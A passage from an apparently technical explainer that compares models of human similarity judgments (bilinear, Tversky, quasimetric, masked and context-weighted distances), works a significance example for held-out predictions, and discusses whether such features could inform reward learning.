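| Circles when the reference changes | Bilinear score | 15 | Wz and Wᵀz |
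| The same, and the features must be open to inspection | Tversky network | 6 per feature, plus 3 | Amounts of each feature |
| Asymmetric ratings that behave like travel costs | Quasimetric | 0 or 1 | φ |
| Different answers in known settings | Distance with masks | 6 per setting | φ before masking |
| Circles around one reference, or shifts caused by a third item | Weights computed from all the items shown | 0 or more | φ before weighting |

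The table omits violations of the triangle inequality because, as explained earlier, they don't require a new model on their own. It also omits projection because the version that best fitted the colours was symmetric.

The richer model should also predict new answers better than the distance. Suppose it gets 10 more of 500 held-out answers right, a gain of two percentage points. Only the questions on which the two models disagree are evidence of which predicts better. If there are 40 of these and the richer model is right on 25, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. A gain of this size wouldn't justify the extra weights without more data.

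A model that predicts similarity answers better might not lead to a better reward, and no published experiment appears to have trained a reward on features from any of these models. Reinforcement learning uses quasimetrics to represent the cost of getting from one state to another, not human similarity judgments. The closest work is *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*, which lets context change how much a named feature matters, as a mask does for a coordinate. It learns those changes from questions about one feature at a time, so it doesn't test whether masks trained on similarity answers would help a reward learner.
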